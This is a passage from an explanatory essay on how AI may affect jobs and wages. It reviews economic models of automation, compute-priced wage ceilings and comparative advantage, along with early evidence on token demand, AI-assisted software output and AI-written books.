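Reliability is a good reason for companies to use AI this way today, but that reason weakens as AI makes fewer mistakes. A tool that helps an electrician's assistant do harder repairs may also reduce demand for fully trained electricians, or the extra pay they earn. A technology can therefore be pro-worker for some workers while harming others.

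Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want governments to encourage such uses, especially in health care and education, where public money already influences which technology employers buy. They point to a 2009 law that paid American hospitals to adopt electronic records and penalised those that did not. The share of hospitals with such records rose from about 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent in less than a decade. This shows that governments can spread a technology quickly, but directing how employers use it is harder. They also propose changes to the US tax code, which treats spending on machinery more generously than spending on workers' training.

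### What a company gains by replacing people

Companies may have good reasons to replace workers with AI even when this hurts companies as a whole. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains how this could happen. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the entire saving. The worker then has less to spend, but most of the lost sales fall on other firms.

In a hypothetical economy of ten identical firms, the firms' workers are also their customers. Each firm can save 40,000 dollars a year by replacing a worker with AI. The worker's lost spending reduces the ten firms' combined profits by 50,000 dollars, or 5,000 each. A firm that automates on its own gains 35,000 dollars, so every firm has a reason to automate. When all ten do, each saves 40,000 dollars but loses 50,000, so every firm is 10,000 dollars a year worse off than if none had automated, and ten people have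 lost their jobs.

Each firm would automate even if it knew this, because a firm that held back would still suffer from the others' layoffs while saving nothing itself. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that more competition and better AI can make the problem worse. They propose a tax on automation equal to the harm each firm does to others. In this example, the tax would be $45,000 for each worker replaced, which is more than the $35,000 the firm would gain.

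The example exaggerates the danger because it ignores what happens to the savings. If the firms cut their prices, customers have more to spend elsewhere, and if profits rise, the firms' owners have more income. Displaced workers may also find other jobs and start spending again. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that the trap can still occur in a model of the whole economy, but only if such adjustments are slow or incomplete. The trap is therefore a serious objection only if AI displaces people faster than they can find new work.

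Even companies that begin by using AI to help their staff may later have reason to replace them. If the tools make workers more valuable, their pay may rise, which increases the saving from replacing them. By using the tools, workers may also provide the information needed to automate the rest of their jobs. In April 2026 Meta began recording employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and screens to train its AI. *Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) reports that many employees believed the data would train systems to replace them. More than 1,600 signed a petition asking Meta to cancel the programme or make it optional, and by June the company had scaled it back.

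Gans and Landry show that this dependence can give workers some bargaining power. An employee can withhold context, leave unusual cases unexplained or talk to customers on channels that the company doesn't record. Workers who expect to lose their jobs once the training is finished also have less reason to fear dismissal. In the model, a firm that pays only wages has to pay these workers more, and may automate more slowly as a result. If it can credibly promise a bonus for completing the training, both the delay and the workers' gain disappear.

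## The case that AI replaces cognition in general

The case for more human work depends on people keeping some tasks that AI can't do as well or as cheaply. The opposing case is that people won't keep such tasks, because AI is becoming able to do nearly everything people can do, including the new tasks that its spread creates.

Each earlier machine made one kind of work cheap and left people as the only source of flexible thought, the ability to take on an unfamiliar task without anyone having to build a new machine for it. This describes the difference from AI more precisely than the common contrast between muscle and brain. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, writes that machines used to replace physical effort and complement human thinking, whereas AI increasingly replaces the thinking, but adding machines, compilers and telephone exchanges all replaced mental work too.

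Flexible thought protected workers in two ways. They could do the work a machine left undone, as handloom weavers did when yarn became cheap. If another machine took over that work, they or their children could learn a different trade. A general substitute for human thought would threaten both protections. In the terms of the complement case, it would be a cheap input with a high elasticity of substitution, S, in every trade at once, including those that displaced workers might try to enter.

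### Breadth, speed and new tasks

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei accepts that machines have been good for workers in the past and uses farming as the standard example. Better ploughs first made farmers more productive. Threshing machines and seed drills then took over parts of the job, which made the farmers' remaining work more valuable. Eventually tractors and combine harvesters did almost everything and farm jobs disappeared, but people moved into factories and later into offices.

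Amodei places the Jevons effect in the middle of this sequence. This helps explain why he cited the Jevons paradox in May 2026 as a reason to expect more work, while warning that AI is moving faster than past technologies (Fortune, 2026). AI could raise demand for programmers for some years and later do their whole job. Amodei worries about the stage after that, when displaced workers look for other work.

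AI's breadth could make that search much harder. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law call for similar general abilities, so a graduate who can't find work in one field can try another. If AI did the entry-level work in all three, those alternatives would disappear together. Amodei also expects AI to overtake weaker workers before stronger ones in each field. Displaced workers across fields would then share a lower general ability, which is harder to change than a lack of training.

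New kinds of work have been an important source of jobs for people displaced by technology. According to the Carnegie Endowment, 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. Amodei argues that AI with the same general abilities as people would be good at the new jobs too, and so calls it "a general labor substitute for humans".

Korinek and Suh (2024) argue in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that new jobs mostly combine old elementary tasks in new ways. Someone who writes instructions for an AI model, for instance, decides what result is needed, drafts a request, reads the answer and judges whether to try again. People did all of this long before such models existed. A machine that can do the old tasks may therefore be able to do the new job, though doing each task separately is easier than combining them well over weeks of work.

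The speed of AI progress matters because people need years to retrain. Amodei says that within two years AI models went from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some of Anthropic's engineers. AI companies also look for tasks that a model does badly and train the next one on them, so people may not keep those tasks for long. Faster change does not in itself prevent employment from recovering, as Amodei acknowledges, but it makes the transition harder.

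In October 2025, the economists Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, in *Discussion*, named the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 as a case where AI might need vastly more computing power to match people. The best AI score was then 16 per cent, while people averaged 62 per cent. AI scores rose steeply over the following months. Solving puzzles is not a job, but the example shows that it is unsafe to count on a particular weakness of AI lasting.

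Amodei runs a company that benefits if customers believe AI can do most work, and the essay's most detailed evidence about jobs comes from software. Economists have tried to state the argument more carefully by asking how pay would change if the claims about AI were true.

### Whether human tasks run out

Korinek and Suh model the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task people can. They divide all work into elementary tasks and rank these by complexity, meaning how much computing power a machine needs to do them. In the model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level keeps rising.

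The long-run outcome depends on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. The human brain is finite, which suggests that there is, and in that case machines will eventually be able to do all of them. If there is no limit, some tasks will always remain for people, and pay can rise forever provided that enough of those tasks are very hard to automate.

Pay can fall long before machines can do everything. The table applies Korinek and Suh's formula to one of their examples, an economy with ten units of capital for each unit of labour. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is only 0.2, so producers can't easily make up for a shortage of one task with more of another. Pay and output both start at 1, and capital stays fixed.

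| Share of tasks machines can do | Pay | Output | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 80% | 6.6 | 7.3 | 91% |
| 82% | 6.8 | 8.2 | 84% |
| 87% | 4.4 | 10.4 | 43% |
| 90% | 1.6 | 11.0 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 1.0 | 11.0 | 9% |

At first, automation lets people concentrate on fewer tasks. The economy can't grow without those tasks, so employers compete for workers and pay rises almost sevenfold. Once about 82 per cent of tasks are automated, too many workers share the remaining tasks, and pay falls. At 91 per cent, the 9 per cent of tasks that still require a person no longer keep everyone busy. Some people have to do work that machines can also do, and everyone's pay drops to what it would cost to use a machine instead.

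Investment can delay the fall, because more machines make people scarce again. With 100 units of capital per unit of labour, the last stage begins only when machines can do 99 per cent of tasks. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment, and they simulate four versions of it:

- Human tasks have no maximum complexity, and automation continues at a steady rate. Output and pay rise forever at about the pace of the past century.
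- Machines can do everything within 20 years. Growth is much faster, but pay collapses as full automation approaches.
- The same happens within five years, with growth about ten times as fast as in the first version.
- AI automates many tasks quickly and then meets a long series of harder ones. Pay collapses, but recovers once investment catches up.

The 20-year and five-year dates come from a forecast that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023. These dates and the range of human tasks are assumptions of the model, so the simulations can't show which version is likely. Nobody in the model is unemployed, because pay falls until employers hire everyone. In a real economy, minimum wages and benefits would probably turn some of that fall in pay into unemployment.

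Society could also keep human labor scarce on purpose. Korinek and Suh consider jobs, such as priest and judge, that we might reserve for humans even when machines could do them. With enough of these jobs, pay could keep growing after full automation became possible.

### Pay tied to the cost of computing

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) studies the economy after AI has become a general substitute. Restrepo, who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, mainly assumes that AI can do every kind of work if it has enough computing power, and that total computing power grows without limit. This includes physical work, which computers do by controlling machines. Restrepo also assumes that enough computing power can make up for the lack of a human touch. Thompson and colleagues doubt this for work such as professional sport, where people pay to watch because the athletes are human.

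Restrepo then separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. Bottleneck work includes producing energy and doing science, and supplementary work may include hospitality and crafts. AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human because the computing power needed to do it is worth more elsewhere.

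In this economy, an hour of human work can't cost more than the computing needed to replace it. Suppose replacing an hour of a bookkeeper's work takes five units of computing, and each unit costs 6 dollars to rent. An employer will then pay the bookkeeper at most 30 dollars an hour, however valuable the accounts are. People who still do supplementary work earn less than it would cost to replace them with computing, because otherwise employers would automate the work.

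*Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?* (Zhu, 2026) gives rough figures for such ceilings. In 2024 and 2025, an H100, a chip widely used for AI, cost about 2 dollars an hour to rent. If one chip can do in an hour what a person can, the ceiling on that person's pay is 2 dollars an hour. If the person is twice as productive as the chip, the ceiling is 4 dollars. The ceilings in Zhu's examples range from 5 cents an hour, for simple tasks that a small model can do, to 10 dollars. These figures are illustrative and apply only to tasks where AI can fully replace a person. Most professionals earn far more than 10 dollars an hour, so either AI can't yet replace much of what they do or employers have been slow to use it.

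Restrepo concludes that everyone can still work and that total pay is at least as high as before automation. But labour's share of income falls towards zero, because computing power grows faster than the population. If machines had 99 times the computing power needed to replace everyone's work, labour would get at most 1 per cent of income. The title refers to how the economy would barely shrink if half the population stopped working.

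The claim about total pay rests on a thought experiment. If AI made workers poorer, a group of them could leave and produce things without AI, earning what people earned before. In a competitive economy, the group must therefore earn at least that much by staying. Restrepo notes that the argument can fail if people also need land or other scarce resources, because the group would have to compete with AI for them. The argument also applies to workers as a whole, so some skills could still lose most of their value.

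Restrepo's baseline is an economy without AI or any other computing. Thompson and colleagues point out that workers today already benefit from partial automation and might lose from the rest. Both can be right. In the earlier table, pay after full automation is the same as before any automation, as Restrepo's result allows, but 85 per cent below its peak during partial automation.

Pay could also fall suddenly during the transition. When computing is scarce, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move, but when computing is plentiful and firms are waiting for better AI, they automate a task as soon as AI can do it. Pay for a skill could then stay high while one essential task still needs a person and drop at once to the cost of the computing when AI learns that task, as Patel imagined for the last one per cent of a job.

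### The reply from comparative advantage

The best-known reply, which the economist Noah Smith makes in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, is that people can have work even if AI is better at everything. Computing power is limited, so using it for one job means not using it for another. People have a comparative advantage in the work where the computing needed to replace them would be most valuable elsewhere, relative to what they produce.

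In Smith's example, one unit of computing could provide $1,000 worth of medical appointments or $2,000 worth of engineering. A human doctor provides a $200 appointment in an hour. AI is five times as good a doctor, but it makes sense to use the computing for engineering and let the human doctor see the patient.

This example also shows how much the doctor could earn. Providing 200 dollars' worth of appointments with AI would take a fifth of a unit of computing. If a unit is worth 2,000 dollars in engineering, that fifth costs 400 dollars, so patients are better off paying the doctor anything up to the 200 dollars the appointments are worth. The first row of the table shows this case, and the other rows change the amount of computing needed or its value in other uses.

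| Computing needed to replace an hour of the doctor's work | Value of one unit elsewhere | Cost of replacing the doctor for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 units | $2,000 | $400 |
| 0.2 units | $100 | $20 |
| 0.002 units | $2,000 | $4 |
| 0.002 units | $20,000 | $40 |

In the second row, so much computing is available that its remaining uses are worth little. In the third, better software lets AI do the same medical work with a hundredth of the computing. The doctor can find work in every row, but in the third can charge at most 4 dollars an hour. Comparative advantage therefore protects employment much better than it protects pay.

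Smith expects the value of computing to keep rising, because a richer society will want more from AI. In Restrepo's basic model, that value settles at a fixed level, because extra computing can expand every important kind of work together. But in a version where AI does scientific research, better technology raises the value of both computing and human work, so pay can keep growing even as labour's share of income shrinks. Smith and Restrepo disagree partly about whether the value of computing will rise faster than the amount of computing needed to replace a person falls.

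That amount has been falling quickly. According to an article on the economics website Econlib, the cost of running an AI system as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024. The decline may slow, according to the article, because chip components are approaching the size of an atom, with room for only about a 140-fold improvement. But that figure compares lengths, and if engineers could shrink a component to a 140th of its length and width, nearly 20,000 times as many would fit in the same area.

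Software has mattered more than chips. Thompson and colleagues report that, between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models by the equivalent of a 22,000-fold increase in computing, while more efficient hardware contributed a 45-fold gain. They expect algorithms to reach limits too. They also cite an analysis that found employing people could remain cheaper for decades, even for visual tasks that computers can already do.

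Jobs can also disappear when pay falls very low. Amodei points out that if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, even small costs of dealing with people could make them not worth hiring. If an hour of someone's work saves an employer $4 of computing but costs $5 to explain and check, the employer would lose money even if the person worked for free.

### When pay falls below the cost of living

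Smith says comparative advantage makes well-paid work possible but does not guarantee it. It helps people most if AI's limits are specific to AI, such as a shortage of chips. But people also need energy and land. If AI's owners can outbid everyone else for them, food and fuel could become unaffordable, much as horses lost their place in cities to more profitable uses of the land. Smith thinks governments would probably limit or tax data centres before that happened.

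Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that AI able to do any job could lower pay in the same way as adding more people to the workforce. Employers pay a worker about as much as one more worker adds to output. As AI workers are added, each additional worker has less equipment and land to work with and so adds less to output, which could push pay down.

Suppose that, in a standard production formula, 60 per cent of income goes to labour, 30 per cent to equipment and buildings, and 10 per cent to land. If AI increases the effective workforce 100-fold and nothing else changes, pay falls by 84 per cent. If equipment and buildings also grow 100-fold, pay falls by 37 per cent, because the amount of land stays the same. Technology would then have to raise the output from the same workers, equipment and land by about 58 per cent to bring pay back to its old level.

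A 58 per cent improvement is modest over a few decades, and AI could speed up invention, so Barnett thinks pay may rise for many years after AGI arrives. But eventually technology will approach physical limits while land stays scarce. Barnett puts the chance that pay falls below what people need to survive at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years. These are personal guesses rather than results of the formula. Even then, people could live well on dividends or government payments.

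### How easily AI replaces people

Both sides' predictions depend heavily on S, which here is how easily employers can replace people with AI. There is little direct evidence about it. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, models an economy in which better AI raises pay unless S is above a threshold. Yango considers such a high value implausible, so pay rises in the main results. But much of the evidence for a lower value comes from industrial robots and other earlier machines, and the dispute is over whether AI will replace people more easily than those machines did.

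Such numbers can be uncertain even within a single industry, as an estimate based on data from AI companies shows. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked whether AI that does AI research could speed up progress without more computing power, which depends on whether more research labour can make up for fewer experiments. They collected figures on staff, pay and computing for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

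One version of the analysis compares computing per employee with the price of computing relative to pay. As computing got cheaper, the companies used far more of it per employee, which implies an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. On that estimate, they could easily substitute computing for research labour.

In the other version, they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive even though computing got cheaper. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that companies need researchers and experiments in fixed proportions.

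Choosing one version over the other can reverse a forecast. Suppose e is 1.5 and experiments account for 40 per cent of research costs, so k is 0.4. By the complement formula, k × (e − S), a one per cent fall in the cost of experiments raises demand for researchers by 0.6 per cent if S is zero, and reduces it by about 0.4 per cent if S is 2.58.

The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training its models, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Their staff numbers include people who don't do research, and some of their pay figures come from job advertisements.

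Neither number measures how easily AI replaces workers, even at AI companies. The data cover human labour and the computing that researchers use for their experiments. AI systems that do research appear only in the theory, where Whitfill and Wu assume that they replace human researchers perfectly. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether AI can replace an accountant or a nurse.

A better estimate might not stay accurate for long either. In Korinek and Suh's example, the elasticity between tasks stayed at 0.2, but people still became perfectly replaceable at the margin once machines could do enough of the tasks. Data from an earlier stage would have shown people and machines as strong complements.

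### What a record of past cases can prove

For two centuries, machines have displaced workers and employment has eventually recovered. To judge what this implies for AI, we need to know how people chose these cases, whether the cases are independent, and whether they all left people with cognitive work that machines couldn't do, which is now in doubt.

People who expect AI to create jobs tend to cite industries that grew, such as Bessen's three. A list of handloom weavers, cotton pickers and working horses has the opposite bias. The broader study by Blien and colleagues, which found moderate job losses, is a better guide to what usually happens within an industry. More reassuringly, displaced workers, or the next generation, usually found jobs elsewhere.

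Those recoveries were not independent. Spinning mules, cotton gins and power looms were all part of the same cotton boom. More generally, displaced workers recovered because other employers needed people, partly for flexible thinking that no machine could do. In Jabberwocking's *Please God, no more about the Luddites*, the blogger Kevin Drum argues that there has been only one real Industrial Revolution, so the record is a sample of one. That goes too far, since recoveries differed a great deal between places and periods, and we can learn from those differences what helped. But they all depended on machines being unable to think flexibly, so they can't show what happens when machines can.

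One theory is that employment recovers after any new technology. Another is that it recovers only while people are the sole source of flexible thought. Both predict every past recovery equally well, so someone who considered them equally likely before looking at the cases should still do so afterwards. Likewise, workers in Korinek and Suh's example would have seen pay rise through the first 80 per cent of automation, and could not have predicted the later fall from that record.

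Drum makes a different mistake when he argues that true AI could, by definition, do any new job better and more cheaply than a person, so mass unemployment must follow. A definition can establish what AI can do, but AI's cost depends on how much computing it needs and what else that computing could be used for. Readers of the blog also objected that Drum had assumed his conclusion, since the dispute is about whether AI will become that capable.

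History is still useful on that question, because people have mistaken earlier machines for general substitutes. Drum quotes the financier Steven Rattner, who recalls a 1960s warning in Life magazine that automation would make jobs scarce. Neither that warning nor Leontief's about computers came true in the following decades. These failed predictions are a reason to be cautious when experts say that a new machine can do almost anything. They don't show what would happen if the experts were right, because none of the earlier machines had such general abilities.

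Direct evidence about AI is therefore more informative than another example from the past. Useful evidence would include how well AI handles unfamiliar work, how much that costs, and how long people keep an advantage in the jobs they move to. If AI is a general substitute, people who leave one occupation because of it should lose the next one to it before they have time to build a career there, unlike the young women who became typists instead of telephone operators.

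## Whether cheaper AI has brought more use and more output

The argument that cheap AI will create work depends on demand. Researchers have begun to measure how much AI people use, how much they produce with it, and how much of that output other people want. These measures are easy to confuse, but a company could use ten times as much AI to write twice as much software and still attract no new customers. So far, AI use has grown enormously and output substantially, but the audience for that output has grown much less in the markets where anyone has counted it.

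### Cheaper models and heavier use

AI companies charge other businesses by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues studied this market in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models, and from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They collected prices from July 2023 and usage throughout 2025, and rated the models with an index of eight tests.

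Within two years, the price of a model about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, fell to a thousandth of what it had been. But the average price customers paid hardly changed during 2025, staying near $1 per million tokens for text sent to a model and between $2 and $4 for text a model produced. Customers kept moving to better models, which often cost about as much as the ones they replaced.

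Use grew quickly. OpenRouter handled over 100 trillion tokens in 2025, and Azure handled about as many in the second quarter alone. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that business spending on access to AI models through services like these rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by midyear.

This rise in spending is weak evidence of elastic demand, because AI also became more capable and many companies were only starting to use it. A law firm that would not have trusted a 2023 model with a contract at any price might pay for a 2025 model mainly because it is better.

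### How strongly buyers respond to price

The simplest way to estimate the price elasticity of demand for AI is to compare the price and use of different models. In *State of AI* (2026), which also uses OpenRouter data, a model that costs 10 per cent less gets only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. That implies an elasticity of about 0.06, but the comparison is misleading because the best models tend to be both expensive and popular.

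Demirer and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing companies that run the same open-source model, which anyone can download and offer to customers. Because the model is the same, price differences between these suppliers don't reflect how capable it is. They estimate an elasticity of 1.08, or 1.11 in their preferred version, which also allows for lasting differences between suppliers and daily changes in each model's popularity. The margin of error runs from roughly 0.7 to 1.5.

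This estimate is for a single supplier, which can take customers from its rivals by cutting its price. OpenRouter's software also sends many requests to cheaper suppliers automatically. The elasticity for the whole market must therefore be lower, and Demirer and colleagues conclude that a Jevons effect is unlikely in the short run.

Demand could be much more elastic in the long run than daily price changes can reveal. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, a report on a workshop of economists, notes that large fixed costs drive companies' decisions to automate. If tokens become 10 per cent cheaper this week, an insurer won't spend $500,000 rebuilding its claims system around AI, but it might if they become 90 per cent cheaper.

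When prices fall this far, small differences in elasticity produce large differences in use and spending. If the elasticity were 1.11 throughout, a thousandfold fall in price would raise use about 2,100-fold and roughly double spending. If it were 0.5, use would rise only 32-fold and spending would fall by 97 per cent.

Two model launches in February 2025 provide some further evidence. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, customers switched to it from its predecessor almost one for one. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models. After its release, total use grew by about as much as people used the new model, and no rival visibly lost customers. This suggests that cheap models can attract new uses, though one launch is weak evidence.

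### Why more use of AI need not mean more work for people

Demand for workers may not rise even if demand for AI is elastic, because companies may be using AI in place of people. Under the formulas for two inputs, a one per cent fall in the price of AI raises its use by k × e + (1 − k) × S per cent, but changes demand for the people who work with it by k × (e − S) per cent.

Suppose AI accounts for 20 per cent of a product's cost, so k is 0.2.

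| Price elasticity of the product (e) | Ease of replacing people with AI (S) | Change in use of AI | Change in demand for workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.5 | +1.1% | +0.6% |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | +1.1% | −0.2% |

Use of AI rises by the same amount in both rows, so sales of tokens can't show which situation workers are in.

Heavier use may also add little to what a company produces. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* describes how a company that used to check one transaction in ten might have AI check all of them, and might ask several models to check the same thing. But it cites a test in which nine leading models, acting as judges, together provided only about as much information as two independent judges would.

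### Twice as many code changes

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by the number of pull requests each engineer completed per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at the company and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

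The company reached its target after ten months. Active developers made an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12 per cent at first, and the gain reached about 46 per cent as developers used AI more. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 and affected everyone at once, so AI may or may not have caused it. Two other methods put the average gain at only 14 to 18 per cent, with margins of error that include zero, though they probably understate an effect that grows over time.

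The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Human reviewers could not keep up. The total number of pull requests tripled, partly because the company had more active developers, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. People reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, and reviewers commented on 21 per cent, down from 39 per cent. AI reviewed 84 per cent, up from about 19 per cent. Reviewing complements writing code, so cheaper code should have created more work for reviewers. It created some, but the company gave most of the additional reviewing to AI within months.

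The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so there was no obvious collapse in quality. But this measure misses faults that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain.

The company's use of AI grew much faster than its output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on its main AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose by about 70 per cent, so the AI cost per pull request rose from less than $2 to about $19. He and colleagues have no data on what the extra changes were worth to the company's customers. They regard the company as close to a best case, since it put no limit on AI spending and had many new projects. In its older programs, the gain was only about 12 per cent and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

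### From code to finished software

A second study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), follows software further towards the customer, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

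The study covered three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; interactive agents, which write and edit code alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which carry out a task alone. The table shows how much activity had increased about six months after adoption.

| | Autocomplete only | All three kinds of tool |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | about 1,630% |
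| Files changed | 51% | about 290% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 10% | about 30% |

The increase shrinks at almost every stage between writing code and releasing software. Lines of code are a poor measure of output because AI tends to write longer code than people do. Releases are closer to what users receive, but the researchers could not isolate how much autonomous agents contributed to them.

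The averages also count developers who write very little code as much as those who write a lot. Interactive agents raised commits by 217 per cent among the least active quarter of developers, but by 62 per cent among the most active quarter, who did most of the work. Weighting each group by its previous output lowers the average rise from 109 per cent to about 70 per cent. Some of the gain may also be because developers adopt new tools when they are about to be busy. Commits showed a lasting 23 per cent rise after developers adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI.

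Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks at later stages, such as reviewing and publishing. Using autocomplete figures, they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the work arriving from one stage and the human effort at the next. Combined with their other estimates, this means even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by at most 59 per cent if people at that stage worked no more than before. They describe the model as highly stylised and its results as suggestive.

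An elasticity this low would help people who review and test software, because even a modest rise in sales would create more work for them. But newer tools may already have raised the elasticity. Interactive agents increased files, commits and pull requests by far more than the model predicts, probably because they also do some of the later work. The software company that turned to AI reviewers is an example of AI doing this later work.

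### Whether anyone uses the new software

More software is also reaching the public. Developers released between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone and iPad apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. The number of new Android apps had been falling for years, but recovered from about 42,000 a month in January 2025 to about 60,000. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000.

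Demirer, Musolff and Yang then measured how much people used each month's new apps in their first three months, counting ratings for Apple apps and downloads for Android apps and Chrome extensions. Total use was roughly flat for Apple and Android apps and continued to decline for Chrome extensions. More new products also drew few users. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 per cent during 2025.

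The researchers conclude that the extra apps did not even suit people's tastes better, but the figures don't quite rule out that possibility. If 14 per cent of the 100,000 apps released in April 2026 reach ten ratings, that is 14,000 apps, compared with at most about 10,500 a month before (21 per cent of 50,000). The number of apps with a modest audience may therefore have grown even though most of the additional apps failed. People could be replacing popular apps with more specialised ones that suit them better, without using more apps in total.

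App stores are also a poor test of the Jevons argument, which depends on lower prices. Most phone apps are already free to download, so cheaper coding can't lower their price. App stores also exclude most of the software that companies build for their own use or sell directly to other companies. If a small shop uses AI to write its own stock-control program, the shop gets software it wanted, but the download figures don't include it.

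### Books, images and legal work

Books show a similar pattern over a longer period. According to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, about 300,000 new e-books a month appeared on Amazon by late 2025, roughly three times as many as before ChatGPT. In *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) find that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI-written text and readers used these books less than others. Average sales ranks and reader ratings got worse.

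Still, the number of books with a modest readership rose. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books modestly increased consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated a gain of 7 per cent in 2025. Most of the difference in readership came from which authors used AI, so the low average readership partly reflects less successful writers publishing more.

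Goldberg and Lam (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion about creative goods such as images. They find that AI increased the quality and variety of both what sellers produced and what people bought. But AI products also replaced work made without AI, and creators produced less of that work. So consumers can want the extra output even as demand for human creators falls.

There seem to be no comparable measurements for legal services or translation. Chang expects some of the gain in law to be more thorough work on each case, as clients and courts come to expect whatever the technology makes possible, and a count of cases would miss this. Chang also suggests that cheaper compliance could encourage governments to write more rules, which would create more legal work. Either change could keep lawyers busy without many new clients, but both are still predictions.

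### Why demand lags behind activity

Human bottlenecks are the best explanation for the gap between writing code and releasing software, but a less convincing one for what happens after release. Some new apps may fail because nobody had time to test and improve them, but the number of releases on Apple's store has at least doubled, so publishing an app is no longer much of an obstacle.

Delays could explain some of the weak demand for apps. People need time to discover a new app and developers need time to improve it, but the app data cover little more than a year of AI agents. Delays are a weaker explanation for books, because releases began to increase soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and three years later readers still used the average new book less than before.

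The remaining explanations are limited attention and saturation, which are hard to tell apart in these data. Readers have limited time, and most phone owners already have an app for each common purpose. If attention is the limit, better search and recommendations could increase the use of new products. But if people already have most of what they want, as they eventually did with cloth in Bessen's model, better recommendations would only help them choose between products.

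Both limits apply less strongly to software that runs in the background. A program that matches invoices to deliveries takes up no one's leisure time, and a company will pay for it if it saves enough money. New demand from cheaper coding therefore seems most likely in business software, where public data are also scarcest.

The gap between activity and finished products also affects how much demand has to grow to protect jobs. To keep the same number of developers busy, customers need to buy about 30 per cent more software if releases are the right measure of output, but nearly three times as much if commits are. Bottlenecks in reviewing, testing and publishing give demand more time to grow, but as AI takes over those tasks, demand will have to grow more.

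## Jobs so far in exposed occupations and in supporting trades

Extra output helps workers only if employers need more people to produce it. By mid-2026, total employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had mostly not fallen, but young people were finding it harder to get jobs in them, and call-centre employment had begun to fall. Building data centres had created work for electricians and other trades. Most of this evidence starts in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, so it covers less than four years.

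### Software developers, translators and radiologists

Software development is the best current test of the direct case, because AI has sped up few other occupations as much. Developers' share of American employment has kept rising since AI began to write much of their code, as Noah Smith shows in a September 2026 essay on Noahpinion, and this looks like a Jevons effect.

But the total includes developers who build AI products or adapt them for customers, whose work complements AI, and it doesn't count them separately. Figures for the industry are also weaker than those for the occupation. Insee, the French statistics office, reports falling employment in computing businesses in both the United States and France in *Avec l’essor de l’intelligence artificielle générative, l’investissement numérique tire davantage la croissance* (2026). The industry and occupation figures can both be right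 because many developers work for banks, shops and manufacturers.

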